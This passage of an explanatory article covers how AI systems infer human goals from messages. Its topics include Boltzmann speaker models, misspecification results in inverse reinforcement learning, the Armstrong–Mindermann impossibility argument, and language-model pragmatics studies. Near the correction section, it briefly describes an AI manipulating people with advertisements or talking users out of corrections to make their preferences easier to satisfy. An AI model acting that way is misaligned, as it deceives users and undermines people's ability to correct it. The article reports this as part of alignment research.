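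By this measure, the Boltzmann model can't guarantee a good answer if the person's behaviour differs from it at all. Someone who very slightly prefers one hotel behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers the other, so a tiny error in the model can make the AI infer the wrong preference. The measure counts this as a complete reversal, but the mistake would matter less to the guest, who barely cares which hotel they get.

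The guarantee also fails if the model is slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose the assistant assumes that rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. A reward function could give 900 points for entering a courtyard and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone who discounts by 10%, the two cancel out and don't affect behaviour. For someone who discounts by 9%, the later loss is worth 910 points, so entering the courtyard leaves them 10 points worse off. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand would make that 10,000 points, so even a tiny error in the discount rate can have a huge effect.

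Few people value courtyards like this, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions beforehand might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't among them. They prove a similar result for errors about what each action leads to, such as an assistant wrongly assuming that a visitor knows the door is locked. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to every model that derives behaviour from the best achievable value of each action.

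The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues describe average error under favourable conditions, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee for every possible reward function. Together, the results suggest that improving a speaker model will usually help, but that a model that fits behaviour well may still infer the wrong goal.

Even realistic errors in a model of a person can do serious harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always used the Boltzmann rule. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one farther away. The Boltzmann robot infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Banerjee and colleagues found a simulated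 driving scene in which even the best-fitting combination of rewards, noise and discounting couldn't capture the behaviour of a driver with limited attention.

### Setting β for each type of feedback

Some wrong assumptions about the speaker do less harm than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a model of a perfect chooser tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds. Skalse and Abate add that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β. This is because choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A robot that assumes half the true β therefore infers rewards twice as large, but their ranking stays the same.

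This works if the robot has seen plenty of behaviour and is free to rescale the rewards. An assistant with one message and a fixed list of goals meets neither condition. In the first hotel table, if the assistant assumes β = 5 when the user's true β is 1, it is 93% confident that the user wants the lowest price, instead of the correct 66%. Assuming too low a β makes it underconfident, which may only lead it to ask an unnecessary question.

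Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, also found in simulations that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Part of the reason is that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the person's true reward function is at most exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much worse the choice was than the best one. For a user who wants good value, writing "cheap" has a shortfall of 0.5, so the limit is 0.61 at β = 1, 0.08 at β = 5 and 0.007 at β = 10. A robot that assumes a high β therefore treats a single slip as strong evidence against the person's true reward function.

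Underestimating β can cause errors too, although it did less harm in the simulations. Ghosal and colleagues argue that assuming a low β does no harm if the person chooses perfectly, because the true reward function still explains the choices as well as any other. But they overlook that a low β can make a different reward function fit better. For example, if a user slightly prefers the cheap room and picks it, a robot that assumes a low β will calculate that the choice is more probable for someone with a strong preference.

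One remedy is to measure β separately for each type of feedback. In a calibration phase, the person pursues a reward function that the robot already knows, and the robot picks the β that makes their feedback most probable. In simulations with Boltzmann noise, 20 pieces of calibration feedback gave results close to those obtained with the true β.

β also affects which type of feedback is worth asking for. At high β, a robot learned most from full demonstrations, but at low β it learned more from simple comparisons between two options. Someone who chooses almost at random from a huge range will usually do something uninformative, whereas a well-chosen pair leaves out the uninformative options. By the same reasoning, an assistant may learn more from a hurried user by offering two hotels than by asking them to describe their ideal one.

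In a study with seven people, the controls for giving demonstrations were hard to use precisely, while comparisons were easy to make. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. It helped most when the robot could choose which of the two to ask for. The sample was very small, and the study didn't include language. Calibrating β for messages would require people to write requests on behalf of someone whose preferences the system has been given, much as the FlightPref customers did.

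Fitting β can partly make up for systematic errors that the model leaves out. It helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment, though the robot still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. For some strengths of bias, every reward function the researchers tried fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the robot couldn't have identified the right one with any value of β.

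*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that to follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, a person would have to know the precise value of every option and then choose noisily among them. Someone still finding out what they like doesn't know these values. The paper considers a weaker assumption, that the person's total losses from bad choices stay small in the long run, and finds that it isn't enough to recover their full preferences. Such a person may never reveal how they rank the options they reject.

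### Inferring the kind of speaker

The AI could avoid assuming a kind of speaker by inferring it along with the goal, as the best mushroom listener did with the guide's horizon. This is difficult because one message has to provide evidence about both.

Suppose Bob starts with a 0.70 probability that Alice chooses her messages carefully and a 0.30 probability that she sends true messages at random. Circles are again common. When he hears "red", he can do little better than guess which object she means, as in the earlier table for ε = 0.3. His probability that she is careful also falls to 0.42, because a careless Alice often says "red" about a circle.

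He learns much more if she then shows him the object. If it is the circle, she was certainly careless, and if it is the triangle, the probability that she was careful rises to 0.82. An assistant gets similar evidence whenever a user accepts or corrects its interpretation. But corrections can be wrong too, and without some assumptions about the person, the assistant cannot tell their goals from their errors, however much of their behaviour it observes.

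Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get the extra evidence from a language model. Like Xing, they let β vary between the comparisons that developers use to train language models:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

D is a judge model's estimate of the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as sticking with a bad plan because of money already spent. The threshold t sets how high D must be before the choice loses influence, and k sets how abruptly that influence falls. If D is well above t, β is close to 0 and the comparison has almost no effect on training.

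The researchers tested this on questions covering 29 kinds of bias, with simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. A model trained with a separate β for each comparison gave it 67.6% of the time.

The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it systematically mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. Real preferences are harder to judge because many have no correct answer to check against. A user who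 insists on a disappointing hotel after paying a deposit may be reasoning badly about money they can't recover, or may just like the hotel. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a model decides which of a person's choices reflect what they really want.

Lowering β also discounts a suspicious choice without reinterpreting it. For the visitor who asks to go through a locked door, this would discard good evidence that they want to reach the library. To use that evidence, the assistant has to work out which mistake the visitor made.

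## Can more messages separate a person's goals from their limits?

If an assistant can't tell from one message whether a visitor is mistaken about a door, it could wait for more messages. How much they help depends on what the assistant already assumes about people's mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that without any such assumptions, an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation still can't work out what the person wants.

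### Many goals fit the same words

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's biases, limits and false beliefs. A pair is compatible with the person if p(R) gives the behaviour the observer sees. For any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

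The argument carries over to messages. Suppose a user asks for a cheap hotel before every trip. At least four pairs predict this equally well:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses messages |
|---|---|
| The lowest price | Usually picks the message that serves this goal best |
| The highest price | Usually picks the message that serves this goal worst |
| To send exactly these messages | Always succeeds |
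| Nothing | Sends these messages regardless |

Under the Boltzmann rule, the helpful speaker and the contrary speaker send each message with the same probability, because the product of β and the utility stays the same if both change sign. For example, a speaker with β = 4 who wants the lowest price behaves exactly like a speaker with β = −4 who wants the opposite. An assistant that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the helpful speaker will therefore have the same odds after a million messages.

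Few users are contrary in this way, but ordinary differences in belief can also make one choice fit opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting as if he holds them, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence shows that he has them. Similarly, a user who asks for a hotel on Mill Street may want quiet and believe the street is quiet, or want nightlife and believe it is lively.

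Most ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious than this one. Doubling every reward is harmless, for example, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve many other ambiguities. When the person's limits are also unknown, the possible error is much larger. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible.

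### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
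2. A program that already produces the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce an absurd pair. It can give 1 point to whatever the person would do and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that always takes the action with the most points.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the contrary speaker is about as simple as the helpful one.

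"About as simple" means within a small fixed number of instructions, and that number depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. For instance, the sensible pair would have to specify how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

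That last step is the most open to doubt, since the shortest description of human behaviour might derive that behaviour from human goals and limits. Even then, the sensible pair would only be as simple as the absurd ones, and its reversal would be almost as simple. In a note introducing Armstrong's blog version of the argument, Rohin Shah says the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity. He still takes it as a sign that the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models would fail too.

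### Assuming something about how people err

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. Wentworth's communication prior is one such assumption. It holds that people choose words to be understood, which rules out the contrary speaker but isn't enough to determine whether the user who asked for Mill Street wants quiet.

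A reader of Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions might be enough. That morning the reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when stabbing oneself was also possible, and they thought this was enough to reject the reversed goal. Armstrong replied that rejecting one reward function gives at most one bit of information and leaves a vast number of others. For comparison, a list of 100 yes-or-no preferences has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so picking out one takes at least 100 yes-or-no answers. The reader answered that one example can eliminate whole families of reward functions, which is true if the AI knows how to generalise from it, but that it knows this is a further assumption.

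Obvious assumptions can also be false. Suppose an AI assumes that people pursue their goals better than chance. Suppose also, as in another reply to the same reader, that human activity is making a terrible future more likely than random action would, for reasons nobody yet understands. The AI might then conclude that people want that future.

A follow-up post, *Humans interpreting humans*, proposes using the judgements people make about one another. Most people agree that somebody who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. The post assumes that such judgements reveal something about what the person wants and how rational they are. This would give an AI a very large supply of evidence, because people constantly explain each other's behaviour.

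However, the judgements don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If half of observers think a guest who keeps a disappointing booking is being stubborn and the other half think the guest likes the hotel, we can't use the assumption to decide which half to believe.

### Learning the errors from known goals

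An AI could instead study people's mistakes in cases where it already knows what they want. Economists use a similar method to learn about beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis server. If researchers assume that the server wants to win the game, they can infer the server's beliefs from the server's choices, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs.

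Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn a person's planner this way. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A model that treats mistakes only as random noise can't be used to determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A program with data on the same student misjudging other deadlines might be able to distinguish the two.

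The test used simulated people on small grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of person. One planned perfectly, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or subject to temptation in one of two ways. Each kind also had a noisy version. The program received 8,000 examples of a person's behaviour. In one method, it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them, learned a model of the person's planning from those, and then inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. In another, it received no rewards and learned them together with the planning model, which had first been trained to plan almost perfectly.

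The table gives the share of the best possible reward that an AI would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted a perfect planner's moves on new grids.

| Method | Reward, all 12 kinds of person | Reward, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
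| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near-perfect | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation, perfect planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but the neural network only approximated the planner, which lost much of the benefit. When the person planned perfectly, exact calculation earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Exact calculation did badly on average because it assumed perfect planning, and it earned less than 10% with two of the noisy kinds of person.

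The method with no starting assumption about rationality shows the impossibility result in practice. It predicted a perfect planner's moves better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless, because it had found a combination of goals and planning that fitted the behaviour but had the wrong goals.

Knowing what past speakers wanted can partly replace a theory of their errors. In the locked-door example, a visitor in a hurry mentions the door with an overall probability of about 0.24, and the caretaker with probability 0.9. A help desk that knew what a few hundred past visitors had needed could find both figures by counting, without modelling anyone's beliefs, and would reach the same posterior probability, 0.71, that the visitor is in a hurry. But if the university then put a sign on the door, fewer visitors would believe it was open, and the desk would have to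 count again, whereas a model of beliefs could predict the change.

Shah and colleagues make a related assumption, that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They consider it a strong one, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. The method also needs a source of known goals. The help desk learned what its past visitors needed by asking them or by seeing where they went, and it had to interpret both their answers and their destinations. Assigning goals to people, as the flight experiment did, avoids that problem, but people may word a request differently when the preferences are their own.

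### When mistakes are informative

An AI that knows how a person errs can sometimes learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. *Human irrationality* illustrates this with a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars however much they care about speed, so the merge doesn't reveal that preference. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead behaves differently depending on the preference, and swerves off the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them.

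This test had four possible reward functions. The researchers scored each inference by its log loss, which converts to a typical probability for the true reward function. That probability was 0.50 for the driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.44 for five steps and 0.25, the same as guessing, for seven. In tests on small random problems, almost every type of bias the researchers tried, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did.

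They also prove that behaviour with Boltzmann noise can reveal a person's reward function completely in cases where perfect choices reveal nothing. Suppose two users prefer quiet rooms, one with a utility gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 3. If both chose perfectly, they would book the quiet room every time. At β = 1, the first books it 73% of the time and the second 95%, so over 20 bookings the assistant would see about 15 quiet rooms from the first and 19 from the second, and could use the difference to infer how strongly each prefers quiet.

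This works only because the assistant knows β. At β = 2, a gap of 0.5 would also produce the 73%. The researchers found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference and keeping the prior. But knowing the right type of bias often did better than the noisy model, even with the wrong strength. An assistant might therefore benefit from knowing that a user tends to overlook later steps, without knowing how many. It would still need a source for that knowledge, so informative mistakes don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, though they make finding the right assumptions more worthwhile.

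### People who are still finding out what they like

More messages are most likely to help if a person's mistakes fade over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering they like thrillers best. A recommendation system has data on which films the person picks, but not on how much the person enjoys them.

If the system can assume only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks toward zero, it can't recover their full preferences, but it can make good recommendations by suggesting whatever they chose last time. When the person faces only one recurring choice, the paper proves that the system's total loss exceeds theirs by at most the loss from one choice.

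The paper's stronger assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a constant β, using estimates of their own tastes that approach the truth. This person continues to choose less-preferred films occasionally, so the system can learn the whole ranking by counting choices. Suppose the choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns, and β is 1. Thrillers are then worth log 2 (about 0.69) more than comedies and log 6 (about 1.79) more than westerns. The paper proves that estimating rewards from such frequencies works in the long run, because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record.

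The researchers only conjecture some of their other guarantees for this kind of learner, and their proofs hold only if the errors shrink quickly enough. Someone who never tries documentaries because they wrongly expect to be bored doesn't meet that condition. A longer record would only make the system more confident that they dislike documentaries.

### Mistaking means for ends

A person's choices can mislead an AI that misunderstands the reasons for them, even if the person makes no mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If they enjoy vegetables more, an assistant should cook them more often. But if they dislike vegetables and eat them for their health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

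Confusing a person's goals with their limits can be disastrous. A passport application can illustrate the three abstract states in the paper's main example. Suppose a day in the passport queue is worth −1 to someone, the day they receive the passport is worth 20, and any other day is worth 0. After receiving a passport, they wait about 100 days before they can queue for the next one. The best plan is to queue for a day, collect the passport and wait, which earns an average of about 0.19 a day.

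Suppose an assistant sees how readily the person joins the queue and concludes that queueing is worth 1 point a day. Under that scoring, the plan that is actually best earns 0.21 a day, while staying in the queue earns 1. The assistant therefore keeps the person in the queue forever, which actually earns −1 a day, the worst possible result. Any score for queueing above about 0.2, only a hundredth of the passport's value, would have the same effect.

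Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning from comparisons makes this error. The method assumes that people compare two short pieces of behaviour only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what each is likely to lead to. If the comparisons are between single steps, the reward the method learns for each state is that state's entire future value, plus a constant. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error, which remains even with unlimited data.

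Confusing means with ends does the most damage where people can reach the end only rarely but can stay at the means as long as they like. Marklund and colleagues say that their formal definition of this confusion is probably too strict for real cases. But requests often name means. Someone who writes "get me a place in the passport queue" hasn't mentioned a passport as something they want, and a hundred similar requests wouldn't add that information, though asking what the place is for might. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested looking for a simple goal that the person pursues effectively, but noted the same problem, that this tends to find simple means instead of ends.

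### "That is not what I meant"

People can tell an assistant when it has misunderstood them, which is in practice the most useful reply to the impossibility argument. Suppose the assistant says to the visitor, "The courtyard door is locked. Do you want the library or the door?" If 95% of hurried visitors and 5% of caretakers answer "the library", that answer raises the probability that the visitor is in a hurry from 0.71 to 0.98.

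The proof also covers corrections. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including every correction the person would make. A contrary speaker who wanted to avoid the library would answer "the library" exactly as often as a helpful speaker who wanted to reach it. The answer is useful only because the assistant already assumes that people try to answer such questions helpfully.

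A correction can also come from the same mistake as the original message. Suppose the assistant sends the visitor along the corridor without mentioning the lock, and the visitor replies, "I said the courtyard door." If 60% of hurried visitors and 90% of caretakers would object in this way, the probability that the visitor is in a hurry falls from 0.71 to 0.62. If the visitor objects three times, an assistant that treats each objection as new evidence would lower the probability to 0.42 and conclude that the visitor is probably a caretaker. But someone who objects because they think the door is open will keep objecting for the same reason. If everyone who objects once keeps objecting, the later objections add no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.62. Telling the visitor about the lock helps more than hearing the objection again, because it changes the belief behind the messages.

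The assistant therefore also needs a speaker model for corrections, which may differ from the one for the first request. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does this for physical demonstrations. Like Merker and colleagues, it gives each feature its own β, but it uses one set of values for the first demonstration, when nobody had directed the person's attention, and another for demonstrations the robot requests. Similarly, an answer to a direct question about price is better evidence about price than a passing mention in a hurried request.

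People's accounts of their own mistakes vary as well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people tend to overlook their own biases and the order of survey questions can change what they say they value. In one experiment, participants sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for one side. An AI that asked people which of their requests were mistakes could get different answers depending on how it asked.

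An AI might even cause the answers it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like what they bought. They also show that an AI that maximises its estimate of what people want can gain by changing people's behaviour, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. An assistant could likewise receive fewer corrections because it had talked users out of making them, so fewer corrections aren't proof that it understands users better.

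### Treating the code as a message

Wentworth's proposal goes further and makes the AI's own design open to correction. An engineer who writes a program is also trying to communicate something, so the AI could treat its source code and its model of the speaker as evidence of what the engineer meant. If the program isn't quite what the engineer intended, the AI might notice and do what the engineer intended instead. To do this, it would need to be able to examine and change itself.

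Wentworth hopes this would create a basin of convergence, a range of starting points from which the AI would arrive at the intended result. The engineers would then only need to get the code and the speaker model nearly right. He suggests that researchers could use small models to measure how wide the basin is and which errors fall within it. Even the assumption that people maximise anything could be temporary, used to start the communication until the AI replaced it with something better.

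A small example shows how such a basin could work. Suppose an AI starts with a probability of 0.6 that a user's "no" means dislike and 0.4 that it means approval. The user arrives late, gets a noisy room, receives a wrong bill and has two other experiences that most people dislike. For each of the five, the AI assumes with probability 0.8 that this user disliked it. The user says "no" every time. After the first "no", the AI's probability that the word means dislike rises to 0.86, and after all five it is above 0.999.

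If the AI had instead assumed a 0.2 probability that the user disliked each experience, the same five messages would have reduced 0.6 to about 0.001. Both versions end up almost certain, but only the first is right. More messages help an AI that starts inside the basin but push one that starts outside it further away.

If the AI can also revise its assumption about what people dislike, it has to compare two complete accounts. In one, "no" means dislike and people dislike noisy rooms. In the other, "no" means approval and people enjoy noisy rooms. Both predict the five messages perfectly, so the messages don't change the odds between them. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair again. The AI could learn the meaning of "no" earlier only because it held its assumption about what people dislike fixed.

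The comments on Wentworth's post describe this trade-off in general terms. If messages can override everything, engineers can correct errors anywhere in the system, including bugs and a wrong choice of concepts. But the system then has no built-in assumptions to fall back on, so it must start inside the basin. Some errors are harder to repair because they affect how the AI interprets the correction. An AI with an outdated map can understand a user who says the map is outdated, but an AI with a bug that makes it skip the word "not" may misread the message reporting the bug.

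Wentworth says the AI would need a good enough model of the person, goals that remain stable when it builds a successor, and a good enough way of referring to human values. He considers the last the biggest obstacle, because researchers don't yet know what kind of thing a reference to someone's values would be inside an AI. He also expects many other approaches to have basins of convergence, but his may have the advantage that researchers could model the basin explicitly.

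The alignment researcher Abram Demski worked on a similar problem in *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda about teaching AI systems correct behaviour (roughly, what they should do). He argues that norms come from complex negotiation between people, so they needn't result from maximising any set of values. If he is right, there may be no single reward function behind people's messages for an AI to find. His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, adds that nobody has a perfect loss function (the score a system learns to minimise) and that optimising an imperfect one amplifies its faults.

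In the discussion of the agenda, Demski agreed that an AI has to recognise human communication as an attempt to communicate, and said his own proposal lacked this. But he thought Wentworth started in the wrong place. Building in one model of communication could leave the system stuck with that model, unless treating the code as a message really did allow the system to reinterpret it. Demski thought this would be very difficult to achieve. He preferred to work out first what it would mean for a system to learn at every level, including how to learn, and then teach it about communication along with everything else.

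Wentworth largely agreed with the criticism. His strategy depends on the AI moving beyond its first model of communication, and he conceded that essentially no theory showed it could. He hopes such a system would have a basin of convergence, but offers neither a proof nor an experiment to show this.

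## Do current language models interpret people in this way?

Wentworth's self-correcting system is still a proposal, but people already send requests to language models. These models learn to predict text, and developers then train them further on human feedback, usually without building in a model of the speaker. The models may still behave as if they had one, because human writing contains many examples of people implying things and others responding to what they meant.

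Researchers can test this through a language model's behaviour. If it has a good speaker model, it should recover the intended meaning of an ambiguous message, infer less from a speaker's wording when the speaker proves careless, and predict the mistakes people actually make.

### Guessing a number from a clue

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested language models on a party game. One player sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and the other player guesses the number. If the scale runs from hot (0) to cold (100) and the number is 70, the clue might be "early winter". The literal meaning of "early winter" doesn't give a number, but the second player can guess something lower than 95 because the first player could have said "the North Pole" for 95.

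The researchers used 50 pairs of opposites with two numbers each. People wrote the clues, and 40 people guessed the number from the best clue in each case. The largest models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed almost as accurately as people. In most model families, the best model's average guesses correlated with people's at more than 0.9. When models wrote out their reasoning, they often compared the clue with others the speaker could have given.

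However, the models were overconfident. For a given clue, people's guesses were spread out, while each model's guesses clustered around a few numbers. Some of the human spread comes from differences between people, but a listener who doesn't know which person is speaking should be as uncertain as that spread implies.

### Training models to compare alternatives

Smaller models do worse at this kind of inference, and Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, tried to improve them without any human-labelled examples. Their method has four steps:

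1. The model writes short situations, each with a question about what somebody means and an answer. It then discards the half that it rates as least suitable.
2. It answers the remaining questions under an instruction to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else.
3. The researchers train the model on the answers it judges correct, but leave out the instruction, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
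4. Further training rewards the model for correct answers, with the original version of the model as the judge.

To test whether the comparison itself mattered, they repeated the whole process with a general instruction to think about the meaning in context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model.

| Test | Before training | General instruction | Comparing alternatives | People |
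|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various kinds of implied meaning | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Indirect yes-or-no answers | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Words standing for something related | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Training with the general instruction raised the average by 3 points, and comparing alternatives added another 2.5. The extra gain is small enough to be due to chance on any single test, but it appeared on all three. The full method also improved two models from other families by 5 to 7 points. One weakness is that the judge agreed with the consensus of human reviewers on only 80% of the 100 examples they checked.

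### Do users prefer replies to what they implied?

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages that imply more than they say. "I don't know how to start this assignment", for example, is a request for guidance. Other messages implied a question or expressed a feeling. GPT-4o sorted the messages into these three kinds and matched the most common human answer on 26 of them. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, the number expected from random guessing.

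The researchers then had several models reply to each message, with and without being told which kind of message it was. The 84 raters found the replies more relevant and of higher quality when the model had been told. The average gains for each kind of message ranged from 0.07 to 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Another 29 people compared ten pairs of replies side by side and chose the reply from the model that had been told in 67.6% of 290 choices. That figure is probably higher than it would be for typical replies, because the researchers used only pairs whose earlier ratings had differed by more than two points.

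These results suggest that users value a correct inference about what they implied. They don't show that a model will make the inference by itself, since the prompt supplied it. They also come from older models. On average, any two people chose the same kind of implication for a message only 61% of the time.

### Withdrawing an inference

Grice's test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it. A listener should also stop drawing the inference for a speaker who turns out not to imply things reliably. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model does this, using a game in which the model builds structures from coloured blocks.

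Suppose someone asks for a stack of three green blocks and then for a yellow stack beside it. Most people would make the yellow stack three blocks high too. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a height or colour only when this kind of inference gives the right answer. The other, Literal Lisa, leaves out just as much, but the inference is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives 8 complete instructions, and the model sees the intended structure after every attempt.

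In one experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. In another, they could ask one question per instruction. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

| Model | Drop in confidence with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
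| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence most when Lisa left something out, but never asked her a question. Gemini asked both speakers about almost every incomplete instruction, although Pia's never needed clarification. Claude hardly distinguished between the two speakers in either experiment.

We can work out from the scoring what a good speaker model would have done. If the builder's inference is right with probability p, going ahead earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, or 20p − 10. Asking first earns 5, assuming the builder then gets the structure right. So the builder should ask whenever p is below 0.75.

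Suppose a builder starts with even odds that a new speaker is like Pia or like Lisa. The inference is right with probability 0.67, so the builder should ask about the first incomplete instruction. If the answer matches the inference, the probability that the speaker is like Pia rises to 0.75. The next inference is right with probability 0.83, so the builder can stop asking. If the answer doesn't match, the speaker must be like Lisa, so the builder should keep asking.

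A builder who knew both speakers from the start could earn 340 points over the 40 instructions. One who always trusted the inference and never asked would earn 240. Based on the averages in the table, Claude earned about 225 points, GPT-5.1 184 and Gemini 166, so all three did worse than the builder who never asked. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but lost more points by asking questions than it gained from the answers.

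People distinguished between the speakers better than the models did. In an earlier version of the game, half of the participants (40 people) asked at least one question. They asked questions about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, although nobody answered them. The comparison is loose, because people needed only effort to type a question, while the models played a text version with points.

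At the end of the confidence experiment, all the models described Pia's instructions as easier to follow than Lisa's, but incorrectly reported that Lisa left out information more often. The speakers actually differed in how safely the models could fill the gaps in their instructions. A model that makes this mistake has found evidence about the speaker but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The instructions in this game were short and formulaic, and developers have since released newer models. The researchers also chose models that had shown some sensitivity to ambiguity in a pilot, and left out two whose confidence stayed at the maximum throughout. The results may therefore make the models of that time look better than they were.

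### Inferring too much

Lisa's instructions show that a listener can go wrong by inferring more than the speaker meant. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found a clear case of this in language models. Researchers told the models about people's choices between sums in two invented currencies, such as taking 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Someone who doesn't care about the currency would also take the larger number, but in every reply the researchers reviewed, ChatGPT-4o interpreted the choice as a preference for Tenits. When the models then chose for themselves, they favoured the currency the people had taken almost as strongly as when people had really preferred it.

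A speaker model would have prevented most of this error. Suppose 10% of people prefer Tenits and always take the 28 Tenits, 10% prefer Tanas and take the Tenits 30% of the time, and 80% don't mind and take the Tenits 95% of the time. Seeing someone take the Tenits then raises the probability that they prefer Tenits only from 10% to 11%, because most people who don't mind also take the larger amount.

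Training a model to look for implied meanings doesn't necessarily teach it to reject unsupported ones. Park and colleagues sorted their models' remaining mistakes and found that missed intentions had fallen from 40 to 22 and overly literal answers from 30 to 15, but unsupported inferences hadn't decreased. Imagining what else a speaker might have said produces possible meanings, but the model still has to check them against the context.

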